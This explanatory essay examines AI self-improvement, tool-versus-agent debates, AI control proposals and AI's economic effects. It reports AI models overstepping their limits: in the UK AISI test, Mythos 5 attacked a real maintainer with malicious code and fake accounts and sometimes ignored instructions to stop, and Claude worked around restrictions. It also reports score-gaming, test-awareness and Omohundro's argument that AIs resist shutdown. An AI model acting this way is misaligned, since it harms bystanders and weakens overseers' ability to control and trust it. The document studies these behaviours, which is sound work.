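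Staff told METR's researchers that AI was helping people do research more than it was contributing on its own, though METR saw signs that independent contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of the findings. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said METR had concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

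### AI doing research on its own

METR tested AI's ability to do research without human help on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and the test, contestants made 82 improvements and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models tried to improve on a record from March 2026, each with a budget of up to $10,000 per attempt.

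GPT-5.5 reduced the training time by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain, so $10,000 of human work would produce a gain of about 4%. That estimate is very uncertain, and companies have since built stronger models. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could find real improvements to AI training by themselves, but less efficiently than people once the budget was large.

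AI has been far more successful in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before a new model, the one with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce major results. It repeatedly answered questions that employees who had once worked in mathematics and related fields had long thought about.

AI can therefore do important original research in at least one field. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the lower loss was not necessarily the reason, because the models may also have been improving in other ways.

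A computer can check a proof with little computation, but AI research relies more on experiments, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges. He still thinks a similar surge of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, because researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. If many such ideas remain, a model good at finding them could make rapid progress with few experiments.

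The measurements therefore support part of what each side said in July. AI already helps to build better AI, as Altman said, and at Anthropic it has probably helped to raise the pace of progress substantially. People still run the research, as Riemer and Peter said. Nobody has yet observed AI running all of a leading company's research, or progress that keeps accelerating without more people or chips. Companies have kept adding chips, so a further rise in speed would not by itself show that AI can sustain the acceleration alone.

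This could change soon. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic within the next year, though it had little confidence in that assessment. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### What "85 percent" self-improvement could mean

Salim Ismail, who ran Singularity University in its early years, told a conference in October 2026 that recursive self-improvement had already reached about 85%. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard explains this as meaning that each new model is used to build 85% of the next generation. In the same talk, Ismail told his audience to beat anyone who predicts artificial general intelligence with a stick until they define it. His own figure needs a definition too, because it could mean at least three things:

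- **AI writes 85% of the code.** Suppose that coding takes a third of the work on a new model. Even if AI wrote its share instantly, the whole project would go only about 1.4 times as fast.
- **AI does 85% of all the work.** If AI did its share instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project could go at most 6.7 times as fast.
- **AI is responsible for 85% of the progress.** METR's central estimates for Anthropic give a much lower figure. Anthropic now makes 1.9 years of progress in a year, at the old rate. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 years, it contributes about 0.7 years, or less than 40% of the total.

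Ismail also said that AI's capability doubles every ten weeks, which would be a 37-fold increase each year. METR's faster trend for task length is about a tenfold increase each year. Ismail's claim means little unless he says how he measures capability.

A percentage can also understate how much work remains. Companies automate the easiest work first, so the last 15% could include choosing which ideas deserve a large training run, and could take longer to automate than the first 85%. Ismail asked what happens at 100% and said nobody knows. In the simple model of software progress, even complete automation would lead to an explosion only if r, the returns to research, were above 1.

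## Whether AI systems still behave as tools

AI could do all the research on its own successor and still be a tool, provided people chose what it worked on and could stop it. The claim that AI will stop being a tool therefore needs evidence of its own. Four questions make the definition of a tool precise enough to test:

1. Who sets the goal?
2. Who chooses the steps?
3. Does the system stop when told?
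4. Who answers for the result?

| | Pocket calculator | Chatbot | Personal agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The user | The user | The user, in broad terms |
| Steps | The manufacturer, in advance | The chatbot composes the answer, and the user decides what to do with it | The agent, including whom to email and what to buy |
| Stopping | It stops after each sum | It stops after each answer | Usually, but it may already have spent the money |
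| Responsibility | The user, unless the calculator is faulty | The user or the company that offers the chatbot | The user or the company, often with no clear rule for dividing the blame |

Suppose someone asks a personal agent to arrange a birthday dinner for eight. The agent emails the guests, picks a restaurant and pays a deposit. The user set the goal but didn't choose the restaurant, and a command to stop may come too late to recover the deposit. The agent also has to adopt smaller goals, such as getting a slow guest to reply, and the user never said how persistent it should be.

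Letting an AI system choose the steps of a task is ordinary delegation. A manager who lets an employee plan a trip still controls the company, though people who hand over enough decisions may find it hard to take them back. The Singularity thesis depends on a bigger change, in which AI pursues goals that nobody gave it or keeps going when told to stop.

Responsibility depends on law and custom as well as on the machine. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on wrong fare information from the airline's chatbot. Air Canada had in effect suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected the idea.

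### The argument that tools become agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the Singularity Institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents, and proposed building powerful AI as a tool. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his main example, Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but only displays them, leaving the driver to decide whether to follow one.

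*Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions of the two kinds of system. Both calculate which action would most increase some chosen quantity. A tool then describes that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries it out. Suppose someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it finds that killing everyone would work as well as curing every disease. An agent might start killing people, while a tool would show both plans to a person, who would choose the cures.

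This protection depends on the person understanding the plan. A driver can see that a route leads into a lake, but someone who needs AI because the problem is too hard for her may not notice an error in step 900. Like Vinge's captors, she would be acting on advice she can't check.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that an AI looking for the best way to use its owner's resources has to count itself as one of them. If it is more capable than the owner's staff, the best plan may be to put the AI in charge. The AI can reach this conclusion without wanting power, and the owner can still refuse.

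Owners may not want their AI systems to remain tools. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that agents will win out over tools because they are more useful. Agents can act without waiting for a person to approve each step, a large advantage in share trading, for example. They can also think better, because they can choose which data to learn from and which calculations deserve more time. Branwen doubts that limiting an AI to answering questions would make it safe. It might steer its users towards easy questions, and people could misuse it even if it worked as intended.

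Later developments support both of Branwen's reasons. AI companies build agents because their users want them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Reasoning models such as o1 do better because they spend more time on a problem before answering.

But Branwen's argument depends on people finding agents more useful than tools, and they don't always. A hospital may prefer software that leaves the diagnosis to a doctor. Buyers also have no reason to want an agent that ignores them, so competition is a better explanation for why companies build agents than for why people would lose control of them.

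In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal has reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. He reasoned that money, computing power and information help with almost any goal, and that a system can't achieve its goal after someone switches it off. In his example, a chess robot wins no games while it is off, so it might resist being turned off and try to copy itself onto other machines, even though nobody programmed it to value survival.

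The strength of this argument depends on the agent's goal. An agent that books one dinner gains nothing from surviving after the booking, while one told to maximise a company's profits for ever would gain a great deal. Omohundro also described these drives as tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. His argument is a reason to design carefully, but it does not show whether careful design can succeed.

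### Proposals for keeping AI a tool

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler objected that researchers usually imagine superintelligence as a single rational agent, an idea they took from idealised models of human decision-makers. He instead proposed a collection of AI services, each performing a limited task with limited time and resources. One service might translate a contract, while others design a chip and test the design. Services could develop new services. The collection could eventually do whatever a superintelligent agent could, without any part of it pursuing a long-term goal.

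Omohundro's argument hardly applies to a translation service that finishes when it delivers the translation. But people could still combine services into an agent. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that anyone who has well-behaved AI could probably use the same methods to build badly behaved agents. It quotes Drexler's later remark that the importance of worries about agents is "assumed, not debated". Drexler's model is a good reply to the claim that superhuman ability requires an agent, but it doesn't rule out people building one.

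Yoshua Bengio, who helped pioneer the neural networks behind today's AI, proposed a "Scientist AI" with his colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of the system would form theories to explain what people have observed, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If asked whether a drug will damage the liver, the system would estimate the chance without trying to arrange a trial or get the drug approved.

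Bengio also wants to use this system to guard agents. Before an agent acts, the guard would estimate the probability that the action causes harm and block the action if that probability is too high. This use assumes, as Branwen argues, that people will keep building agents. The proposal's main difficulty is practical, since its designers still have to show that a system without goals can match the most capable agents and that companies will accept the delays a guard causes.

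In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, argues that people should build, sell and treat robots as property. She reasons that people set robots' goals, either directly or by choosing how the robots learn, so people should answer for what robots do. In her view, treating machines as persons would let their makers escape blame and would divert care from human beings. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier similarly regards computers as passive tools.

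Bryson's case is mainly about how people ought to design and regard AI, and it would still hold up if machines became very capable. But people can own something without controlling it. A farmer is responsible for the damage his bull does when it escapes his control. The Air Canada ruling kept responsibility with the company, as Bryson would want, and courts could keep ruling this way even if owners found their agents harder and harder to stop.

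Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), rely less on the design of the AI. They expect the way companies adopt AI to provide protection, in addition to access restrictions and automatic cut-offs. A business won't trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. An AI that takes instructions absurdly literally should therefore fail at ordinary work long before anyone gives it much power. This prediction assumes that the fault shows up in ordinary work and that companies respond when it does.

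### The July test at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute allowed access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to learn what the model could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

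In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. Mythos 5 was pursuing a goal that people had set, but it chose steps they would have forbidden.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model. Agents on long tasks keep a written summary of their earlier work. The researchers added statements to this summary suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then either let the model continue in a simulation or questioned it about the maintainer.

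After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it still continued the attack in every run with 16 additions. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model therefore usually stopped when told, but it failed to do so 12% of the time, which is too often to rely on. The result may slightly overstate the problem, because people normally give such instructions in a prompt, not in a summary. It also comes from one especially troublesome moment. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in Anthropic's own replays from a particular point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

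Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to measure how common the behaviour was. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted attacks | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
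| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harm or the limits of the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harm or the limits of the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harm or the limits of the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harm or the limits of the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harm or the limits of the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The score for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than it looks. If the model held back mainly because an attack seemed too difficult, a more capable model with the same tendencies might attempt one.

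Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they more often wrote that they might be in a test of alignment (whether an AI reliably acts as people intend). Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models had become safer or had become better at recognising when to behave well.

GPT-6 Astra poses the opposite problem. In 89% of its runs, it correctly noted in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. It might have behaved better if it had believed the targets were real.

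### Tests and ordinary use

A test with open internet access and disabled safeguards differs greatly from ordinary use, which can distort results in either direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared how well six of its models heeded warnings in a test and in similar situations during real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

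The models often recognised that they were being tested but misjudged the test's purpose. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that it measured respect for warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions. The study matched tests with real cases only approximately, but its results are a good reason not to assume that models always behave better when observed.

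Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases from both tests and the company's own use of Claude. Claude had run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool, and submitted forms on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but suspended internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring worked, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*.

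Some of these cases look like clumsiness. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a form without submitting it, but submitted it because it expected another confirmation page. In another, the same model was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) recounts that the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which the site marked as spam. A person who did this might face prosecution, but nothing suggests that the model was trying to mislead an investigation.

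Serious cases appear to be rare. After four incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. The review found those four again and no others of similar severity. People had contributed to those incidents by telling Claude that it had no internet access when a misconfiguration had connected it. The review did not cover the later UK test, and it relied on one AI to recognise the misconduct of others.

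In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading AI models would sabotage research and found no confirmed case.

### Literal-minded software or early loss of control

Industry critics quoted by the Associated Press blame many of the incidents on poor security at AI companies, while others worry that agents could escape human control and follow their own agenda. A less alarming view is that agents are software that pursues a set task too literally, without adequately accounting for what the user would have wanted.

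The best example of literal-mindedness comes from inside OpenAI. Infobae reports that a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent switched off security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them too. Mythos 5 also appears to have been pursuing its assigned task. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks had biased the reasoning, but they lacked the training data to confirm this.

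Software that pursues its goal literally can still escape control. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because its only goal is to win at chess. Mythos 5 continued an attack in situations where it could state, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. That is a failure of control even if a person set the goal, and the damage to a maintainer's project is the same either way.

Several observations would help show whether the problem is becoming more than literal-mindedness:

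- An agent keeps its access, or goes on acting, after it has finished the task.
- It collects money, computing power or copies of itself that the task does not require.
- It resists a clear command to stop in ordinary use, where it has no reason to suspect a test.
- It pursues the same unassigned aim across unrelated tasks.

The 2026 incidents come closest to the third, but the replays that showed Mythos 5 ignoring a prohibition were simulations. None of the published accounts describes an agent pursuing an aim of its own across tasks.

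The most capable AI models are not always the ones that misbehave most, so capability alone does not seem to make AI less like a tool. The security company Gray Swan measured how often models from different companies pursued a high score instead of doing the task they had been given. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the rates as 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, two of the most capable models available, but 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from just 25 scenarios, and a capable model may recognise such tests. Still, differences this large suggest that developers' choices matter a great deal.

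Mythos 5 often answered correctly when someone asked it directly whether the attack would cause harm. A separate system like Bengio's guard might therefore have prevented the attack by asking this question before every risky action. The guard would have to examine the evidence independently, because the agent's own account contained so many bad arguments.

Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that testers found the fault in Mythos 5 before anyone gave it great power, and that Anthropic had restricted the model to a limited group of approved organisations. But METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report gives reason to doubt their confidence in outside controls. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models had been low in July, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR also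 saw evidence, which Anthropic withheld from the public, that led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. If METR is right, the main protection against these models will weaken as they become more capable, and training and monitoring will have to improve at least as fast to compensate.

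## Economic evidence on AI displacing people

AI could take people's place even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. Employers might replace their staff with AI agents, and officials might let AI make more and more of their decisions. Most people could end up with little income or influence.

### How people could lose influence without a revolt

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and also simply by being needed. Even a ruler who cares only about power has a reason to educate his subjects and keep them fairly content, because he needs them to pay taxes and serve in the army. That reason weakens as AI replaces human work.

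Wages pay for most of what companies produce. Labour has long received about 60% of US output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Shops sell coffee because people who like coffee earn money. If AI did the work, workers would receive less money, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. Competition would push companies to rely on AI, since one that required human approval for every decision would fall behind its rivals. Young people might also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would leave employers with fewer skilled people to hire.

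States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so a government with an automated army would have less to fear from its citizens. The best evidence for this part of the argument comes from "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their people. Their governments tend to be less responsive to citizens.

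Culture has depended on people to pass it on, so a belief that destroys the community holding it tends to disappear too. This limits how harmful a lasting belief can be. AI systems that write and recommend material to one another could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies could then imitate it. However, people did much of the spreading, and companies now usually train or adjust their chatbots to avoid the character.

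Losses in one domain can cause losses in the others. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby against limits on it and pay for campaigns that make those limits unpopular. Voters persuaded by the campaigns then elect politicians who remove more limits. Remedies can also do damage. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people rely for their living on a government that no longer depends on their work. If it protects them from manipulative AI by controlling what they read, it gains power over their opinions.

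The argument is plausible, but its historical evidence is thin. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and remains one. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who mostly don't work or fight but do vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those democracies still need the pensioners' children, and nobody has yet seen a state that needs hardly anyone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stopped while employers still needed people for half their work, workers would keep much of their bargaining power.

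### Competition and selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has a further reason to expect people to lose influence. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that natural selection doesn't require living things. It requires only three conditions:

- **Variation.** Individuals differ, as AI agents do in their goals and abilities.
- **Retention.** Later versions resemble earlier ones, as they do when developers build a new model from an old one.
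- **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread more than others, as popular products do.

Hendrycks expects this process to favour "selfish" AI, meaning AI that spreads at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The competitor's agent has more options, so it will generally earn more, and other companies will copy it. After months without a visible mistake, managers stop checking their agents' work, then give them broader goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

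The three conditions do not guarantee this result. Hendrycks also describes the evolution of web browsers, which changed largely to suit their users. Butler's analogy between machines and animals had the same weakness. Hendrycks replies that a product can also spread by merely appearing useful.

A customer will probably get rid of an AI agent that wastes her money, but she may keep one that cheats her competitors. Markets therefore give buyers some protection from selfish AI and everyone else much less, unless courts and regulators make the buyers pay for the harm.

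### Wages when AI can do every task

Economists have modelled what would happen to wages if companies developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in these models means AI that can do all the work people do. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to perform them. As computing improves, machines take over harder tasks, which pushes people into the tasks that remain and lowers wages. Investment in machines has the opposite effect on wages because it makes the remaining human work more valuable. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which effect is stronger.

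| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant share of the remaining tasks each year, never reaching all of them | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Complete in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Very fast at first, but the hardest tasks remain | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

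Wages can collapse before AI can do every task. If machines can do 95 tasks out of 100, everyone competes for the other five, which may not need all the workers. The extra workers have to do jobs that machines can also do, so they earn no more than a machine would. Korinek and Suh's starting values imply that a worker's earnings fall by nearly two-thirds in the collapse, from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5. In the baseline scenario, the economy is by then growing by 18% a year.

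If the model also includes a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. But wages can rise along with the rest of the economy if AI speeds up research as well as production.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a milder conclusion about pay but a similar one about labour's share of income. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, separates "bottleneck" work, without which growth would stop, from "supplementary" work. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, and live music is probably supplementary. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Nobody can earn more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them. Output keeps growing with computing power but wages don't, so labour's share of income falls towards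 zero.

Total wages nevertheless stay at or above their level before AGI. Restrepo's proof is that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In an efficient economy, moving them there can't increase total output, so they must already contribute, and earn, at least that much outside it.

The two models give different results because they start from different economies. In Restrepo's model, workers can restart the old economy with only their own labour. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers start with a large stock of machines that is useless without them, and much of their pay comes from being needed to run it. A zone without AI would need its share of those machines. Restrepo accepts that his wage guarantee fails if other resources are scarce, though he thinks AI would help expand their supply.

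### Keeping a job while losing share

Comparative advantage is the principle that people should do the work they are relatively best at, even if someone else does everything better. Following this principle could keep everyone employed.

A town has 100 people and some AI servers. In an hour, a person can do $50 worth of nursing or $10 worth of engineering. A server can do $100 worth of nursing or $500 worth of engineering. The servers are better at both, but each hour a server spent nursing would cost the town $500 of engineering to gain $100 of nursing. The servers therefore do the engineering and the people do the nursing. Suppose that prices stay the same as the town buys more servers:

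| Servers | Value of AI's work per hour | Value of people's work per hour | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5,000 | $5,000 | 50% |
| 100 | $50,000 | $5,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 | $500,000 | $5,000 | 1% |

Everyone keeps the same job at the same pay, while people's share of income falls from half to a hundredth.

The example depends on engineering staying valuable. If the town had all the engineering it wanted, servers would move into nursing. A nurse does half as much nursing as a server, so she could then earn at most half what a server earns.

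Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. If the servers' owners bid up the price of land and electricity until food and rent cost $60 for each hour worked, the nurses would still have jobs but couldn't live on their wages. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes this objection and gives one researcher's guess that there is a 1 in 3 chance of such wages within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within a century. The logic behind these guesses is sound.

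### What could protect people's incomes

The economics writer Noah Smith expects computing power to remain scarce enough to keep people in work. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he argues that chip owners will use their chips where they earn most and leave other work to people, however many chips exist. Chips are hard to make, and the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Smith's main worry is that data centres will compete with people for energy and land, and he now favours legal limits on how much of either they can use.

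Computing power is scarce, by Restrepo's figures. All the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second, and he cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 for one human brain. Even at the lower estimate, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. If replacing a worker took as much computation as a brain performs, and computing power doubled every year, computers would catch up in about 16 years. But AI may need far less computation than a brain to do the same work, as calculators do for arithmetic.

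Demand for human contact could also keep people in work. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, predicts that as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more on things whose value depends on a human having provided them. He compares this to the move of 40% of American workers from farms to factories and offices. Korinek and Suh find that if societies reserve enough jobs for people, perhaps including judges and priests, wages can keep growing even when AI could do everything. Restrepo is more doubtful, asking whether an anxious patient would insist on a human therapist over an AI that combined the skills of the world's best therapists and was always available.

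Someone also has to pay for human contact. If people earn 1% of all income, they can't make each other rich by selling services such as haircuts to each other. The customers would have to be wealthy owners of AI, or ownership of AI would have to be widespread.

Residents' incomes in the town with 1,000 servers depend far more on who owns the servers than on wages. If the residents own equal shares, each receives $5,000 an hour from the servers, before running costs, on top of $50 from nursing. If one resident owns all the servers, the other 99 receive only the $50 an hour. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it.

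Governments could also use taxes to spread the income, but Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *The future of tax policy* that the main burden will have to move away from labour. They expect taxes on what people consume to become inadequate as well, once AI systems use a growing share of resources. Governments might then have to tax the AI systems directly.

Such policies would work well to preserve people's incomes but are less certain to preserve their influence, because a government that depends on taxes from AI resembles a rentier state. Shares that the government can't easily take back would leave people less dependent on it than a monthly payment would.

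### US pay and employment so far

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Gross domestic income is the total that people and companies earn from production. According to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. Labour's share was 52.8% in the second quarter by another official measure, which covers nonfarm businesses. UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* reports that this is the lowest since records began in 1947.

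Both falls are in the direction the models predict, but AI can't explain most of the long decline. Labour's share peaked at about 58% in 1970 and fell faster from the 2000s, well before companies used large language models. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, points to weaker unions, globalisation and mergers, among other causes.

AI could also reduce labour's share of income without replacing any workers. When a chip company makes record profits from the AI boom, total income rises, so wages make up a smaller part of it even if no one's pay falls.

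US employers added only 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2024, and unemployment was 4.2% in September 2026. But UA.News also cites an estimate that the foreign-born workforce has shrunk by 1.1 to 1.4 million since January 2025, as immigration policy became stricter. A shortage of workers slows job growth without raising unemployment much. Mass replacement by AI should leave many people looking for work. It should also make output per hour rise unusually fast, and that hasn't happened.

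Studies of particular occupations come closer to isolating AI's effect. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations did not show this decline. The comparison controls for company-wide shocks, but not for every other reason to hire fewer junior workers, such as the technology industry's cutbacks after its pandemic hiring boom.

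In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 1%. The two results are compatible if employers keep their existing staff and hire fewer beginners. Both studies use data from before the AI agents of 2026, so they may understate AI's current effects.

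Goldman Sachs analysts estimate that AI could displace 6–7% of jobs while companies adopt it, and they expect it to create new jobs too. Losing that many jobs would be a serious shock for millions of people, though far short of the full automation in the models.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand over decisions to AI as well as work. On 25 November the news site Axios, citing people familiar with internal discussions, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will and should safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* adds that competitors privately worried that such talk would increase political opposition to the industry.

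Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written three days earlier that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier in the month, Sam Altman of OpenAI had considered a bargain in which AI cures cancer but people lose all control over their future. He called it "a terrible sales pitch" and, like Wang, did not name Anthropic.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes the post at length. Amodei argued that people should not trade self-determination for efficiency, even if autocrats decided faster or better, and that this case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished AI running the world from AI doing a particular task, such as driving a car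 or designing a cancer drug.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* cites two earlier remarks by Amodei. In February, he said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, which fits his distinction if he meant particular tasks. In late 2024, he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and give orders to humans. That is harder to reconcile with his post, although he may have predicted it without wanting it.

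All three executives therefore oppose giving AI political power, at least in public. Amodei complained that some of his rivals say AI should be just a tool but don't build their products any differently. He has a point, since OpenAI and Meta also develop agents that make decisions for their users.

Amodei's own distinction between performing tasks and governing is weaker than it looks, because governing consists largely of tasks such as drafting bills, assessing benefit claims and advising ministers. Officials could hand each of these to AI for good reasons, and elected politicians could end up approving decisions they no longer understand. Gradual disempowerment can happen this way even if everyone agrees with Amodei that AI should not govern.

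### Losing jobs, power or existence

Losing a job is different from losing power. A retired teacher has no employer, but she votes, owns her home and can take her council to court. When a dictator seizes control, citizens lose power even if they keep their jobs.

Human extinction would require much more than mass unemployment. Kulveit and colleagues think it could happen if AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people couldn't afford to live. Something similar happened to horses when cars replaced them. According to Noahpinion, the land and care that horses needed became more valuable for other uses. But unlike horses, people can own land, collect dividends and vote to tax the technology that replaces them.

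Smith expects governments to step in before people starve, which is likely as long as governments still answer to those people. Voters with that much control could also make governments share out the income from AI. If people lost that control first, even full employment would not protect them for long.

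## Brain implants, brain emulation and the case for merging

Kurzweil responds to the fear that AI will displace people by predicting that they will merge with it. Whether they can depends mainly on neuroscience and medicine, where his forecasts have been less accurate than in software.

### What the merger requires

Kurzweil's merger depends on nanobots, molecule-sized robots that he expects to enter the brain through its capillaries in the 2030s. In an interview quoted by PC Gamer, he repeated that intelligence would grow a millionfold by 2045. In an earlier interview with WNYC Studios, he predicted a billionfold increase by the same year, but for the whole civilisation of humans and machines. Building more computers could raise that total even if nobody had nanobots in their brain, so only the millionfold figure is clearly about merging.

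A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, so if the nanobots arrived in 2035, human intelligence would have to double every six months for the next ten years. Medical Xpress (2019) describes a paper with a more detailed version of Kurzweil's idea, in which robots would link brain cells to cloud computers in real time. The forecast in the paper was only that this would happen within the century.

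Five things have to work:

1. **Reading.** Devices must detect what a person's neurons are doing and work out what it means.
2. **Writing.** Devices must send signals back that the brain can use.
3. **Bandwidth.** The link must carry enough information in both directions.
4. **Delivery.** Healthy people must be able to get the devices into their brains safely.
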